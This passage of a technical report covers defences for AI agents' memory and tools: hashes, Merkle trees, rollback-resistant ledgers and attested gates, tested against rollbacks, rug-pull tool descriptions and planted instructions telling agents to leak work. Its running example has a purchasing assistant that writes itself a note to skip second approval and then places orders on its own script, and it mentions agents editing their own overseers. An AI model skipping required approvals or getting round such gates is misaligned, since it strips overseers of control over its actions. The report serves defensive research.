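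An easier compromise is to include the memory file's hash in the signed report, while the verifier requires exact matches only for the seven stable components. This would not stop the day-10 order. But if the bank disputes that order later, the company can produce the memory file from that day, and the bank can check that the file's hash matches the one in the report. The company can't substitute a cleaner file, because its hash would be different. The report must date from the right moment, since a hash from the morning of day 9 would identify a file without the note.

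The manifest can also include the settings that determine which notes reach the model, such as the embedding model and the number of notes to retrieve. These settings rarely change. With them and the recorded file, an investigator can repeat the search for the day-10 request and see whether it returns the supplier note.

### A Merkle tree for the documents

The 12,000 documents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, with 20 routine uploads a day in the example. A new difficulty is checking a single document. If the company hashed each document and then hashed the list of 12,000 results, the bank would need the entire list to confirm that one contract belongs to the index. At 48 bytes per hash, the list is 576,000 bytes.

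A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this check much smaller. It hashes the documents in pairs, then pairs the results, and continues until one value remains. For a document d_i, the bottom-level value is

L_i = H(0 || d_i)

and each value above it combines the two below:

P = H(1 || left || right)

The 0 and 1 mark the two kinds of value, so that nobody can present a combined value as if it were a document. With four documents, the tree has two combined values in the middle and one at the top, called the root:

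P_12 = H(1 || L_1 || L_2)

P_34 = H(1 || L_3 || L_4)

root = H(1 || P_12 || P_34)

To show that document 3 is in the index, the company sends the document along with L_4 and P_12. The bank computes L_3 from the document, combines it with L_4 to get P_34, and then combines P_12 with P_34. If the result equals the root in the manifest, the document is in the index. An altered document would give a different L_3, and to reach the same root, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

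Each additional level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. Thirteen levels hold 8,192 documents and fourteen hold 16,384, so a tree for 12,000 needs fourteen. A proof for one contract therefore takes at most 14 hashes, or 672 bytes. Replacing a document requires a new bottom-level hash and at most 14 new values above it.

The tree also helps when the search service runs on another machine. The assistant's measured runtime can hold the approved root and refuse any document that arrives without a valid proof. The operator of the search service then couldn't give the assistant an altered price list.

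The operator could still withhold a relevant document. If a search should return a contract that requires two approvals, the service could instead send five less relevant documents, each with a valid proof. The tree shows that a document is in the index, but it doesn't show that the search returned the best matches. Hashing each document together with its source and stored vector partly addresses this. If the tree covered only the text, someone could change the contract's vector so that no relevant request ever found it.

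Routine uploads still change the root. At 20 uploads a day, the company would have to approve 600 new roots in 30 days if it approved each upload separately, or 30 if it approved one batch a day. The tree makes each review easier because software can compare the old and new roots and follow only the branches that differ. After one replacement, it finds the changed document in 14 steps and can show the reviewer only that document, but the reviewer still has to spot any instruction hidden in it.

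The same construction works for the memory file. After 30 days the file holds 450 notes, and each proof from a tree over them needs at most nine hashes. The proof for the day-9 note is as valid as the proof for any other note.

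## Keeping the measurement current as the agent's state changes

The company can have protected code record the memory file's new hash as the reference value each time the assistant writes to the file. If the file later doesn't match the last recorded hash, something other than the assistant changed it, and the company can detect this without reading the notes. Approving the hash by hand after every note would take too much time, and approving every new hash automatically would let any change through.

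To keep the measurement current, the protected code has to hash every update and link each hash to the one before. It also has to store the newest hash where the host can't replace it with an older one, and check that hash against the actual state before the assistant acts.

### Chaining three updates

A digest is the output of a hash function. Let D_0 be the digest of the assistant's state on day 1, which the company approved. For each later update u_n, the protected code computes

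D_n = H(D_(n−1) || H(u_n))

This applies the extend rule of the runtime registers to the agent's writes. The table follows the day-9 note, the day-12 script and a new, hypothetical event on day 13, when a manager notices a missing approval and has the assistant delete the supplier note. It omits all other notes, and its hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Step | Day | Update | Hash of the update | Digest after the update |
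|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Approved starting state | | 40be |
| 1 | 9 | Add the supplier note | a17c | e2d9 |
| 2 | 12 | Add the order-placing script | 6f05 | 913a |
| 3 | 13 | Delete the supplier note | c8e1 | 07b4 |

If someone removed the script from this history, the last step would combine c8e1 with e2d9 instead of 913a, and the result would no longer be 07b4. Deleting the note on day 13 adds a step and leaves step 1 in place, so an investigator can still see that the note existed and for how long.

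A chained digest identifies a history, but the protected code can't compare it with the files on disk without first replaying every update. Another option is to hash the complete state after each update and keep the hashes in a numbered list. The code then only has to hash the current files to make the comparison. The list has to preserve the order of the updates, because a state hash alone doesn't record how the files came about. After step 3, for example, the state hash is the same as if the assistant had never written the supplier note.

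### Restoring an old disk

On the evening of day 13, the host stops the assistant's machine, replaces its disk with a copy from the evening of day 12, and restarts the machine. The memory file again exempts the supplier from second approval. This is a rollback, which replaces the current agent state with an older version that was once valid.

If the newest digest is stored on the same disk, the rollback replaces it too. The disk then holds digest 913a, which matches the result of replaying the updates on the disk. Signing the digest doesn't help, because the protected code signed 913a on day 12 and that signature is still valid.

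Sealing the files doesn't prevent a rollback either. To seal a file, protected code encrypts it with a key that only the TEE can use and adds a tag that reveals any alteration. This stops the host from reading or forging notes, but the host can still restore an older file, which decrypts correctly because the TEE sealed it.

The TEE's isolation cannot prevent this, since the attack happens while the machine is off. Chockler and Gotsman point out that a TEE protects a program only while it runs, and any state left on disk is vulnerable once the power goes off. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) add in *CRISP* that management software such as Kubernetes routinely stops and restarts cloud services. Each restart gives an attacker a chance to restore an earlier state. The runtime registers don't prevent this, because they reset to zero at a restart and the guest then rebuilds them from whatever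 files it finds.

### Counters and ledgers

The protected code needs a record of progress that restoring an old disk doesn't affect, such as a monotonic counter, which software can raise but never lower. In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's support forum, Sam5 asked whether SGX keeps sealed data fresh. An Intel employee replied that the processor doesn't do so directly but that programs can rely on a monotonic counter. The protected code stores the count with each version of the state. In the example, the restored disk contains a count of 2 while the counter is at 3, so the code stops.

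Counters cause two practical problems. If the machine loses power after raising the counter but before saving the new file, an honest machine looks exactly like a rolled-back one. And a counter inside one machine stays behind when the service moves to another. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) relies on the service's clients instead, so the service can move between machines and still detect a rollback. A client can treat its request as stable once a set number of other clients, typically a majority, have acknowledged it. In tests, a key-value store in SGX ran at 72% to 98% of the performance it had without the method.

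A replicated ledger is a list of entries that several protected machines maintain together. An entry counts once a majority of them have stored it, and nobody can remove it afterwards. Unlike a counter, the ledger keeps the digests as well as their number. It also prevents a fork, in which the host starts two copies of the assistant from the same disk and sends them different requests. Both copies would try to add entry 4, the ledger would accept whichever came first, and the other copy would have to stop.

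Someone could also roll back the disks on the ledger's machines. Chockler and Gotsman study how to build reliable storage from replicas that may fail in this way. Before relying on the ledger, a designer should therefore ask how it recovers from a restart.

### Checking the state before each request

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANTAGENT*, apply a replicated ledger to an agent's instructions, memory and tools. They published the protocol in July 2026 and have since revised it. It has two main parts. The Context Guard runs in the same TEE as the agent and controls what reaches the model. The ledger service runs in TEEs on other machines and stores only digests, not the text behind them. It offers two operations:

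- Commit(ℓ, id, h) adds digest h to ledger ℓ if id is exactly one higher than the last entry's number, and returns a signed receipt.
- GetLatestState(ℓ, n) returns the last entry's number and digest, signed together with the nonce n.

The ledger service looks up its newest entry after receiving the nonce, so both the digest and the signature are current. In an ordinary attestation report, the nonce ensures only that the signature is fresh, and the launch measurement it covers can be months old.

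If the purchasing assistant used ElephantAgent, an employee's request would go through these steps:

1. The guard reads the current tools and memory and computes their digest.
2. It asks the ledger for the newest entry. If the number or the digest differs, the guard stops the request.
3. It keeps the checked copy in protected memory, and the model receives its text from that copy.
4. The model plans, and the scaffold runs the tool calls.
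5. The guard works out what the new state will be and seals a record of the pending change.
6. It commits the new digest to the ledger and checks the receipt.
7. It writes the new state to disk.

Step 3 keeps the checked copy so that the host can't swap the file between the check and its use. After the rollback on day 13, the guard would compute the digest of the day-12 state in step 1 but find the day-13 digest in the ledger, so the request would stop before the model received any text.

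The sealed record from step 5 solves the power-failure problem. After a crash, the guard compares the record with the ledger. If the ledger has advanced, the guard finishes writing the pending change. Otherwise, it discards the change.

Some legitimate changes come from outside this process, such as a manager's edit to the prompt file. The guard treats the edit as tampering until a trusted user approves it. The approval specifies the file and its exact content before and after the edit. The guard then checks the previous state with the old content in place, and commits the new content with the next request. The approval covers only that edit, so a host can't use it to make a different one.

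### What the state includes

ElephantAgent defines the contextual state at step t as

C_t = (T_t, M_t), with digest h_t = H(C_t)

T_t describes the tools, including their names, descriptions, input formats and permissions. M_t is the memory, which Jin and colleagues divide into long-term instructions, the transcript of requests and results, and managed files such as the agent's notes. A component qualifies if the agent uses it as stable input for decisions, software can always encode it the same way, and protecting it is worth the overhead.

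Files in the agent's workspace, such as logs and build output, don't qualify because other programs constantly rewrite them. When the agent reads such a file, the text enters the transcript as a tool result, and the digest covers it from then on.

For the purchasing assistant, the prompt file would be part of the state, and so would the memory file once the company registers it as a managed file. The 12,000 documents would stay outside the state, except for passages the assistant retrieves. A tool's description doesn't contain its code, so the company should also register the tool folder.

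Jin and colleagues define contextual state continuity by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference system in a trusted environment. Let Q be the sequence of requests, including any approved edits, that the real agent completes. Let Ω (omega) stand for everything unpredictable that happened along the way, including the model's outputs and the results of tool calls. The reference system starts from the same approved state, processes Q with the same outcomes Ω, and produces a list of numbered digests:

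(0, h_0), (1, h_1), (2, h_2), …

The real agent has continuity if every state it receives after t completed requests gives exactly the entry (t, h_t). Stopping never violates this definition, so continuity limits what an attacker can make the agent act on but does not guarantee that the agent stays available. A host can always halt the assistant by cutting its connection to the ledger.

A host can also delete the sealed records that the guard keeps on disk. This ends the session, and the user must approve the local files again before a new one can start. If the host has restored the day-12 memory file by then, the user's decision depends on whether they notice the supplier note among the others.

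### What the guarantee assumes

Jin and colleagues prove that ElephantAgent has continuity if these assumptions hold:

- The ledger only grows and always returns its newest entry.
- Nobody can forge the ledger's signatures.
- Nobody can find two different states with the same hash.
- The guard runs as written inside its TEE, and nothing reaches the model without passing it.
- The guard has checked the ledger's attestation report, and the ledger accepts entries only from the guard it belongs to.

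They also trust the user who approves the first state and assume that no attacker controls the model.

The assumption about the guard is the hardest to satisfy in practice. For their implementation, Jin and colleagues searched the source code of DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent scaffold, for every path by which text can reach the model or the stored session. For instance, the harness's own loader reread the instruction file whenever the agent's file tools touched the workspace, so they replaced it with one the guard controls. They also found a gap between the last check of a tool and the moment the harness ran it. In four controlled tests, a tool that changed during this gap ran every time. After they added a check just before the tool runs, the changed tool never ran.

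If they missed a path, the proof would still be correct, but the assumption would be false for that software. A company with another scaffold would have to repeat the search. An agent that is allowed to rewrite its own scaffold adds another risk. It could edit the guard, as SICA could edit its overseer, so the guard has to be outside the code the agent can change.

### Rollback tests

The main rollback test involved two outside code-review services. Version 1 of the agent's instruction file approved Reviewer-A. Version 2 withdrew that approval for confidential work and required Reviewer-B instead. The attacker stopped the agent and restored the state containing version 1. The agent's user, unaware of this, then asked it to send a confidential patch to the currently authorised reviewer. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the patch to Reviewer-A.

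A second test changed a tool's description after the user had approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The change added a hidden instruction to copy internal notes into the request. Jin and colleagues ran both attacks ten times on each system, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model.

| System | What it checks | Successful rollbacks | Successful rug pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Signatures and origins of memory entries | 10 | 10 |
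| A-MemGuard | Whether reasoning from different memories agrees | 7 | 10 |
| MCP Tool Pinning | Hashes of approved tool descriptions | 10 | 0 |
| ACE | Flow of information in the agent's plan | 10 | 0 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Instructions hidden in tool results | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Harness alone | No added defence | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Harness with ElephantAgent | Whether the state is the newest one | 0 | 0 |

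MemLineage failed because every entry in the old state still had a valid signature. Tool pinning stopped all the rug pulls, but it stored its approved hashes with the rest of the state, so the rollback also restored the old hashes that matched. A-MemGuard stopped three rollbacks because its model-based check happened to judge the old policy unsafe for the task. A content filter can look for the hidden instruction in a rug pull, but the restored file was an ordinary policy that the company had once approved.

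The five other defences were not designed to check whether a state is current, so their failures here show that they lack this function, not that they do their intended jobs badly. MemLineage's official code was unavailable, so Jin and colleagues tested a third-party version. They then attacked ElephantAgent's own mechanism in 14 ways, such as impersonating the ledger or crashing the guard mid-update, and all 140 attempts failed. No one independent of ElephantAgent's designers ran these tests.

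On five coding tasks, ElephantAgent took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long as the original harness, after the researchers removed variation in the model's response time. Both systems completed all 50 trials. Communication with the ledger took about 60 milliseconds per trial. Most of the extra time went to encoding, hashing and saving the state on the agent's own machine.

That local work grows with the state because the current implementation processes the whole state at every step. The overhead rose from 23 milliseconds per step with 733 kilobytes of state to 74 milliseconds with 2,911 kilobytes, or roughly 23 milliseconds for each additional megabyte. If the growth stayed linear, a one-gigabyte state would add more than 20 seconds per step. Jin and colleagues suggest a hash chain over the transcript, so that the work depends on the size of the change. A Merkle tree would do the same for a large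 document index.

### Other ways to protect a changing memory

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, chain the operations themselves and not the resulting files. After each tool or model call, their system computes

H_(n+1) = SHA256(H_n || σ || result)

where σ (sigma) is the signature on the request that authorised the call. Each context also has an owner and a sequence number. A request must carry the current number, so an attacker can't reuse an old signed request. A rollback is a different matter, and the outcome depends on where the system keeps the newest hash and number. If they are on the disk that the host restores, they will match the old context.

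Their design can also require proof that an earlier step happened. The purchasing assistant's order tool could refuse to run without a signed record of a second approval, and a sentence in the memory file would not create that record. Someone has to write that rule first, and Rajagopalan and Rao describe policy writing as their biggest limitation. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't verify intent or stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. They report detecting every attack in six categories with 1.8% overhead, but the paper leaves out the full evaluation, and one of the two authors works for the company whose platform the design extends.

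*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) puts an entire memory service inside TEEs so that several agents can share it. To detect rollback of stored files, it keeps a Merkle tree whose root is either stored in the TEE's own non-volatile memory or protected by a monotonic counter service. Checking the tree and moving data across the TEE's boundary reduced throughput by 15 to 20% for scattered reads and writes, and by less than 8% for sequential ones.

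MemTrust also has background workers that periodically read recent entries, summarise them with a language model, and write the summaries back. This happens inside the TEE, which keeps the notes private. But a model running there can still merge three approvals into a general exemption, and the tree will then protect that exemption from tampering like any other entry.

### A note the assistant writes itself

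ElephantAgent's guard treats the day-9 note the same way. When the assistant processes the third order, the model outputs the note, and the guard commits the digest of a state that contains it. On day 10, the memory file matches the newest ledger entry, so the guard releases the file to the model and the assistant skips the approval.

The definition of continuity requires this because the reference system uses the same outcomes Ω as the real one, and Ω includes the model's outputs. If the model wrote a harmful note, the reference system's memory contains that note too. A state is "faithful" in this sense if the agent's normal operation produced it, whatever it contains.

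The distinction between in-band and out-of-band changes therefore predicts the result of the check in most cases.

| Change | Route | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The host edits the memory file | Out-of-band | The guard stops the request |
| The host restores the day-12 disk | Out-of-band | The guard stops the request |
| A manager edits the prompt file | Out-of-band | The guard stops the request until the trusted user approves the edit |
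| The assistant writes the supplier note after three quick orders | In-band | The note passes |
| A supplier's e-mail leads the assistant to write the same note | In-band | The note passes |
| The assistant writes the order-placing script | In-band | The script passes |
| The host alters a document outside the measured state | Out-of-band, then in-band when the assistant reads it | The document passes |

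Jin and colleagues tested the case in the last row. They let the host rewrite a stored advisory in the agent's workspace, adding a notice that told the agent to include its current work in its next request. The guard passed every request in all ten trials, and the notice entered the agent's transcript as an ordinary tool result.

An agent modifies itself through its own operation, so the change is always in-band. In the misevolution experiments, the strategies that made SE-Agent less likely to refuse harmful requests would all have passed a continuity check.

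The check is still useful for a self-modifying agent. If the bank disputes the day-10 order, an intact ledger rules out the possibility that the host planted the note or restored an old file. The ledger and the saved states together also show at which request the note first appeared. The company could let the bank confirm this by placing the newest entry's number and digest in the caller-supplied field of the attestation report.

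### Recovery after someone notices

For harmful changes that arrive in-band, ElephantAgent offers a second property, historical traceability. Every change has a signed place in the history, and the agent can return only to a state that occurred. Recovery needs the records with their receipts, a saved copy of the state from before the harm, an auditor who can identify the first bad step, and a trusted user who starts the process. The ledger can't supply the copy because it holds only digests. A host can't forge a history, but it can delete saved copies and so limit how far back the company can restore the agent.

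Jin and colleagues tested recovery with an advisory from an outside service that contained the same kind of hidden notice. Each session had five recorded steps, and the notice entered at step 3. They gave the verified history to another model, GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to look for directives in retrieved content that departed from the agent's intended instructions. The model identified step 3 in all ten sessions and raised no alarm in ten clean ones. The guard then restored step 2, started a new ledger, and closed the old one with a final entry that no state can match, so the host couldn't restore the contaminated session. The median recovery took 1.8 seconds.

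The purchasing assistant is harder to audit. If the note came from three orders that a manager let through, the retrieved content contains no outside instruction for the auditor to find. The history also covers hundreds of notes instead of five steps. The researchers knew when to start an audit in the experiment, but at the company someone first has to notice a missing approval, perhaps an employee checking invoices or a bank clerk. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful change may go unnoticed for a long time and that periodic audits may be necessary.

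Delay makes recovery harder. Suppose nobody notices the supplier note until the evening of day 20, when the memory file holds 300 notes. The file held between 120 and 134 just before the assistant wrote that note on day 9. Returning to that state would discard 165 to 179 other notes and the day-12 script. The user could add the useful notes back, but would have to work out which of them the supplier note had influenced.

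Deleting only the supplier note would keep the other notes but could leave behind summaries that repeat it. *ChronoMem* (2026) distinguishes this kind of selective forgetting from restoring an earlier version of the whole memory. A user can request the earlier version in ordinary language, but still has to know roughly when the memory went wrong.

Recovery is a rollback, so a system that forbids every rollback also forbids recovery. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier protections for this reason in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*. Their framework, Rebound, allows a rollback when a policy authorises it. These rollbacks can cover program files and configuration as well as data, whereas ElephantAgent restores only the contextual state.

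Restoring part of a system can create a combination of states that never existed before. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans it, and records a clean result. If recovery restores the old files but keeps the agent's later record, the agent may release the infected project as verified. Nobody has forged the record, but it is now attached to files that the scan never covered. Wu and colleagues found such failures in all three kinds of system they studied, which save the agent's internal state, its project files, or its whole machine.

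They also demonstrated a double payment on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. Restoring the agent to a point before a payment does not reverse the payment, so the agent may pay again. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), the receiving service may not recognise the repeat because the model words its request slightly differently after a restore. The survey found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents offer any rollback mechanism, so researchers have had few chances to study such failures.

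ElephantAgent has a related weakness even without a recovery, because tool calls run before the guard commits the new state. A crash between the two can lead the assistant to repeat an order. Jin and colleagues recommend giving each external action a unique key so that the receiving service can reject duplicates. The company should store the purchasing assistant's keys outside the state that recovery restores, or the assistant will lose them along with its notes. The company would also have to cancel the day-10 order with the supplier, because restoring the memory does not withdraw it.

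## Attesting the component that approves changes and actions

A continuity check lets the day-9 note through because the assistant wrote it. The company could instead leave the memory and tools unmeasured and add a gate, a small attested component that every write to agent state, or every action, must pass through. The verifier then needs reference values for the gate and its rules, which rarely change, but not for the 450 notes a month.

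Suppose the gate allows an order only with a second person's signed approval. On day 10 the scaffold retrieves the supplier note, the model tries to place the order without asking, and the gate refuses. The note is still in the memory file, and the attestation report still doesn't cover it. But if the hash of the gate g matches its reference value, and every order passes through g, the bank can conclude:

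order placed ⇒ g allowed it

The agent state s doesn't appear in this statement, so it holds whatever the assistant has written to its files.

For this to work, the approval policy must move out of the prompt file. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that even a carefully worded rule in that file is unsafe, because untrusted text arrives alongside it and can override it.

### Complete mediation

Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) lists three classical requirements for one: it must handle every request (complete mediation), resist tampering, and be verifiable. Attestation helps with verifiability by identifying the monitor's code and rules, as long as the measurement includes both. But a hash of the monitor doesn't show whether the agent can bypass it.

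Finding every way around a gate is difficult. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate inside an operating system for agents. The paper's first version claimed 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated, but a later measurement on the running system found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. The paper withdrew the original claim and now claims complete mediation only for two interfaces, the functions the runtime offers to agents and the tool calls. It also discloses six ungated paths among the system calls.

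The receiving service can make bypassing the gate useless by rejecting any request that didn't come through it. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, every interface that can change the cloud infrastructure accepts only the broker's credentials. Similarly, the gate could generate a signing key pair and put the public key in the caller-supplied field of the attestation report, and the bank would accept only payment instructions signed with the private key. The company would then have to keep the private key away from the assistant, which is easier than finding every path out of the machine.

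*aiAuthZ* (2026) protects such keys by running the gate on a different machine from the agent. The gate's machine also holds the rules and the passwords for outside services, so a hijacked agent can't forge an approval or rewrite its own rules.

The gate also needs correct facts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this condition "faithful observation", and its guarantee depends on both this and complete mediation. If the assistant fills in the field that names the approver, the gate only checks the assistant's claim. The approver should instead sign the supplier, amount and order number, and the gate should check that signature.

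### Code the agent writes itself

The day-12 script causes two problems for a gate. One is that the script's actions may not be visible to the gate. Many gates check each tool call as the scaffold passes it on, and *Tether* (2026) observes that they assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets. Terminal commands have neither. When the assistant runs its script, such a gate receives a command to start Python with a certain file, with no mention of an order.

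*Kairos* (2026) therefore puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so the script's message to the payment service has to pass through the monitor like any other message. The monitor can hold the message while it checks the rules. If it blocks the message, it must notify the agent, which would otherwise carry on as if the order had gone through and might save a note saying that it had.

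The other problem is that the script may run in the same TEE as the gate. A TEE protects its contents from the host, but it doesn't automatically protect one program inside it from another. If the script has the same rights as the gate, it could stop the gate, change its rules or read its signing key. The launch measurement would still match because the hardware took it before the script existed.

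### Measuring the guardrail but not the agent

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who advertises a guardrail, a filter on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, but skips it or alters it in practice. Users can't inspect the agent because its prompts are the developer's private property. The proposed system works as follows:

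1. A public wrapper program f, which contains the guardrail, starts in a TEE, and the hardware measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent as a secret input, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. A user sends a request x, and the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail to produce a reply r.
4. The TEE signs the measurement of f together with Hash(x, r).
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published code, and recomputes the hash.

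Each reply gets its own attestation report. In simulated attacks, the check detected all 10 modified guardrails, all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered replies.

The researchers built the system for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A proxy inside the TEE is the only language model service available to the agent, and it applies the guardrail to every input, output and tool call. Running in the TEE added 25% to 38% to the time for replies and guardrail checks. Generating a report took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the whole guardrail runtime has to fit in memory, which requires a larger machine.

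The guardrail itself made many mistakes. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. For unsafe content its precision P, the share of flagged items that really were unsafe, was 0.59. Its recall R, the share of unsafe items that it flagged, was 0.54. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.56

Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe content, and a reply that it wrongly passed would still come with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also test harmful text against it until some gets through. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof of guardrail execution as proof of safety.

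In a second version, the agent decides when to offer a report, and the hash covers the reply but not the request. Someone could then prove that the agent answered "No" under the guardrail, but not what the question was.

The purchasing assistant's notes would be part of the secret input, so the day-9 note would not change the measurement. A polite sentence about a supplier isn't the kind of content Llama Guard 3 is meant to flag. The company could write its own guardrail that blocks any order call without a signed approval, and the report would then prove to the bank that this rule had run.

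The script is harder to accommodate. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn that the agent might bypass the guardrail if it can execute commands inside the TEE, and their implementation runs the agent, the model proxy and the server that requests reports in the same TEE. A script might, for example, send text straight to that server without involving the model. The researchers suggest limiting the late-loaded agent to prompts and other non-executable material. The assistant could then keep its day-9 note but not its day-12 script. The limit would also exclude SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and any other agent that writes its own tools or edits its scaffold.

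### Separating the agent from the gate in hardware

An agent can keep its self-written code if the hardware prevents that code from accessing the component that approves changes and actions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents in one protected virtual machine. Omega relies on a feature of AMD SEV-SNP that divides the virtual machine into privilege levels. Code at a less privileged level can't access memory reserved for a more privileged one.

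| Privilege level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A monitor that sets the memory permissions and keeps the measurements of what loads after it |
| 1 | The storage system and the orchestrator, which contains the policy engine |
| 2 (lowest) | The agents, any code they run, and the language model |

Agents have no direct network or disk access. To use a tool or contact another agent, they must call the orchestrator, and the policy engine checks the request against the rules before forwarding it. The day-12 script would also have to go through the orchestrator, like the assistant that wrote it.

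Omega's rules can refer to the destination, the function, the values of its arguments and the number of earlier calls. They can also make the system ask for permission. For the purchasing assistant, a rule could read

allow :- endpointIs(payments) ∧ functionIs(place_order) ∧ userAllows(place_order)

Under this rule, the policy engine requests permission, so a note can't cause the model to skip this step. The company would have to send the request to the second approver, not to the employee who wants the order.

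Measuring every component for each request would be slow, since attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega measures these once and stores the measurements in protected memory. After each task it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and combines the new and stored measurements in one report. Measuring the input and result added about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation and used an automated prover to check the protocol. If the hardware attestation works, a report that passes verification implies that a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the requested configuration.

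That configuration includes the agent's code, the model and the policies, but not the agent's saved memory. Omega encrypts each memory entry and numbers it with a monotonic counter, so the host can't edit or roll back the memory, much as with ElephantAgent. The policy engine checks only tool calls and messages between agents, so the day-9 note would enter storage unchecked and reach the model on day 10. The order rule would then have to stop the purchase.

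The researchers tested the policy engine against five kinds of attack, with 20 prompts for each, and ran the tests ten times. Without policies, 90% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. With policies, none of the attacks in four categories succeeded. In the fifth, a hidden instruction increased the amount of a money transfer, and the reported 0% success rate depends on the user refusing when the system asks for confirmation. The researchers wrote a policy for each kind of attack, so the results show that the engine enforces a suitable rule once someone has anticipated the attack.

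The policies only partly restored normal performance. With the model GPT OSS 120B, 99% of prompts led to the correct tool call without an attack, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policies on. Each policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for a call to the model.

The prototype lacked isolation between privilege levels, and the researchers ran their tests without measured boot. The attack results therefore support the policy engine but don't show whether hostile code at level 2 could break into level 1, which is the protection that matters most for an agent that writes its own scripts. The researchers estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

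### Confirming what the agent remembers

Omega's gate controls what the agent does, regardless of what it remembers. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between stored text and the model. It trusts only what the user types and the exact values the user has confirmed. It treats web pages, files and all tool results, including error messages, as untrusted.

PerMIT divides the work between two models. The protected model plans and calls tools. It receives handles instead of untrusted text. A handle is a label, such as h3, that stands for a stored item and reveals nothing about its contents. The other model, the quarantined reader, can search and summarise untrusted memory but has no tools, and its summaries remain untrusted. The protected model can use memory through only seven operations: write, recall, search, summarise, display, confirm and delete.

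In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to e-mail a dentist's phone number to their sister. The protected model calls the e-mail tool with the address the user typed and a handle for the number. A handle always triggers the gate, which shows the user the exact text behind it, its source and the original request. If the search has returned a planted instruction to forward the user's files, the user sees that instruction instead of a phone number and can refuse.

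Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, is that every value that reaches a tool the company classes as sensitive is either one the user typed or one the user accepted, byte for byte, for that tool.

The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ_1 and ρ_2, that have the same starting point, typed input and random choices but different untrusted content. Let DT be the complete record of what the system displayed and what the user decided, and let B be the protected model's behaviour. Then

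DT(ρ_1) = DT(ρ_2) ⇒ B(ρ_1) = B(ρ_2)

Untrusted content can therefore influence the protected model only by changing something in that record.

Both theorems assume that the software labels each item by its true source, never alters a stored item, and displays items faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. The researchers checked the proofs for the single-user case with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, and the results hold for runs of any length. Lean did not check whether a deployed system follows the mathematical model, or whether the person or program at the gate decides well. The bank would also need an attestation report to know that the company was running PerMIT.

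An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the value's position in the call, its purpose or the date. If a user confirms 500 as a price for the order tool, the assistant may later reuse 500 as a quantity without asking.

The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an e-mail plants an instruction in the agent's memory to send private data to an attacker in a later session. Across four models, attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases when the gate accepted everything, and in none when a language model made the decisions at the gate. Because so few attacks succeeded even without any filtering, the test is weak evidence that the deciding models judge well. The deciding models also rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests. In the worst combination, the agent scored 50 for useful work, compared with 90 when every decision at the gate was correct.

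The same tests showed unfaithful observation in another defence, which should have blocked outgoing mail after the agent read untrusted text. With one model, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory setups. The e-mail search tool had marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program, but the check on outgoing mail relied on a different part.

PerMIT's response to the day-9 note depends on where the note came from. If a supplier's e-mail prompted it, the protected model receives the e-mail's text only if the user confirms it. A summary of the e-mail would also need confirmation, and the user would see the sentence about approvals together with its source.

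If the assistant instead generalised from the manager's orders, the protected model can read the messages the manager typed, draw its own conclusion and write the note. PerMIT lets the model read its own notes later without confirmation, but they carry no authority over sensitive tools. The day-10 order can go through without that authority if the employee typed the order details, because every value in the call is then trusted. Action Integrity covers the values in a call, so it doesn't cover the assistant's failure to request approval.

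If the company classed the tool that runs scripts as sensitive, PerMIT would block the day-12 script until someone approved it. The assistant wrote the script itself, so its text matches nothing that a user typed or confirmed. Once it was approved, the assistant could run the same script again without asking. If the script contacted the payment service directly, its orders would bypass the interface that the theorems cover.

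### What a gate can decide without understanding the text

Some rules depend only on the form of a change or action, such as who wrote the change, where it is stored and which tool the action uses. Others require the gate to interpret the text. Here are four rules the company could adopt.

| Rule | What the gate has to know | Day-9 note | Day-12 script |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order without a second person's signature | The tool and the signature | The note stays, but the day-10 order waits | Each order waits, if the script has no other route |
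| No new file in the tool folder without approval | The location | Passes | Waits for approval |
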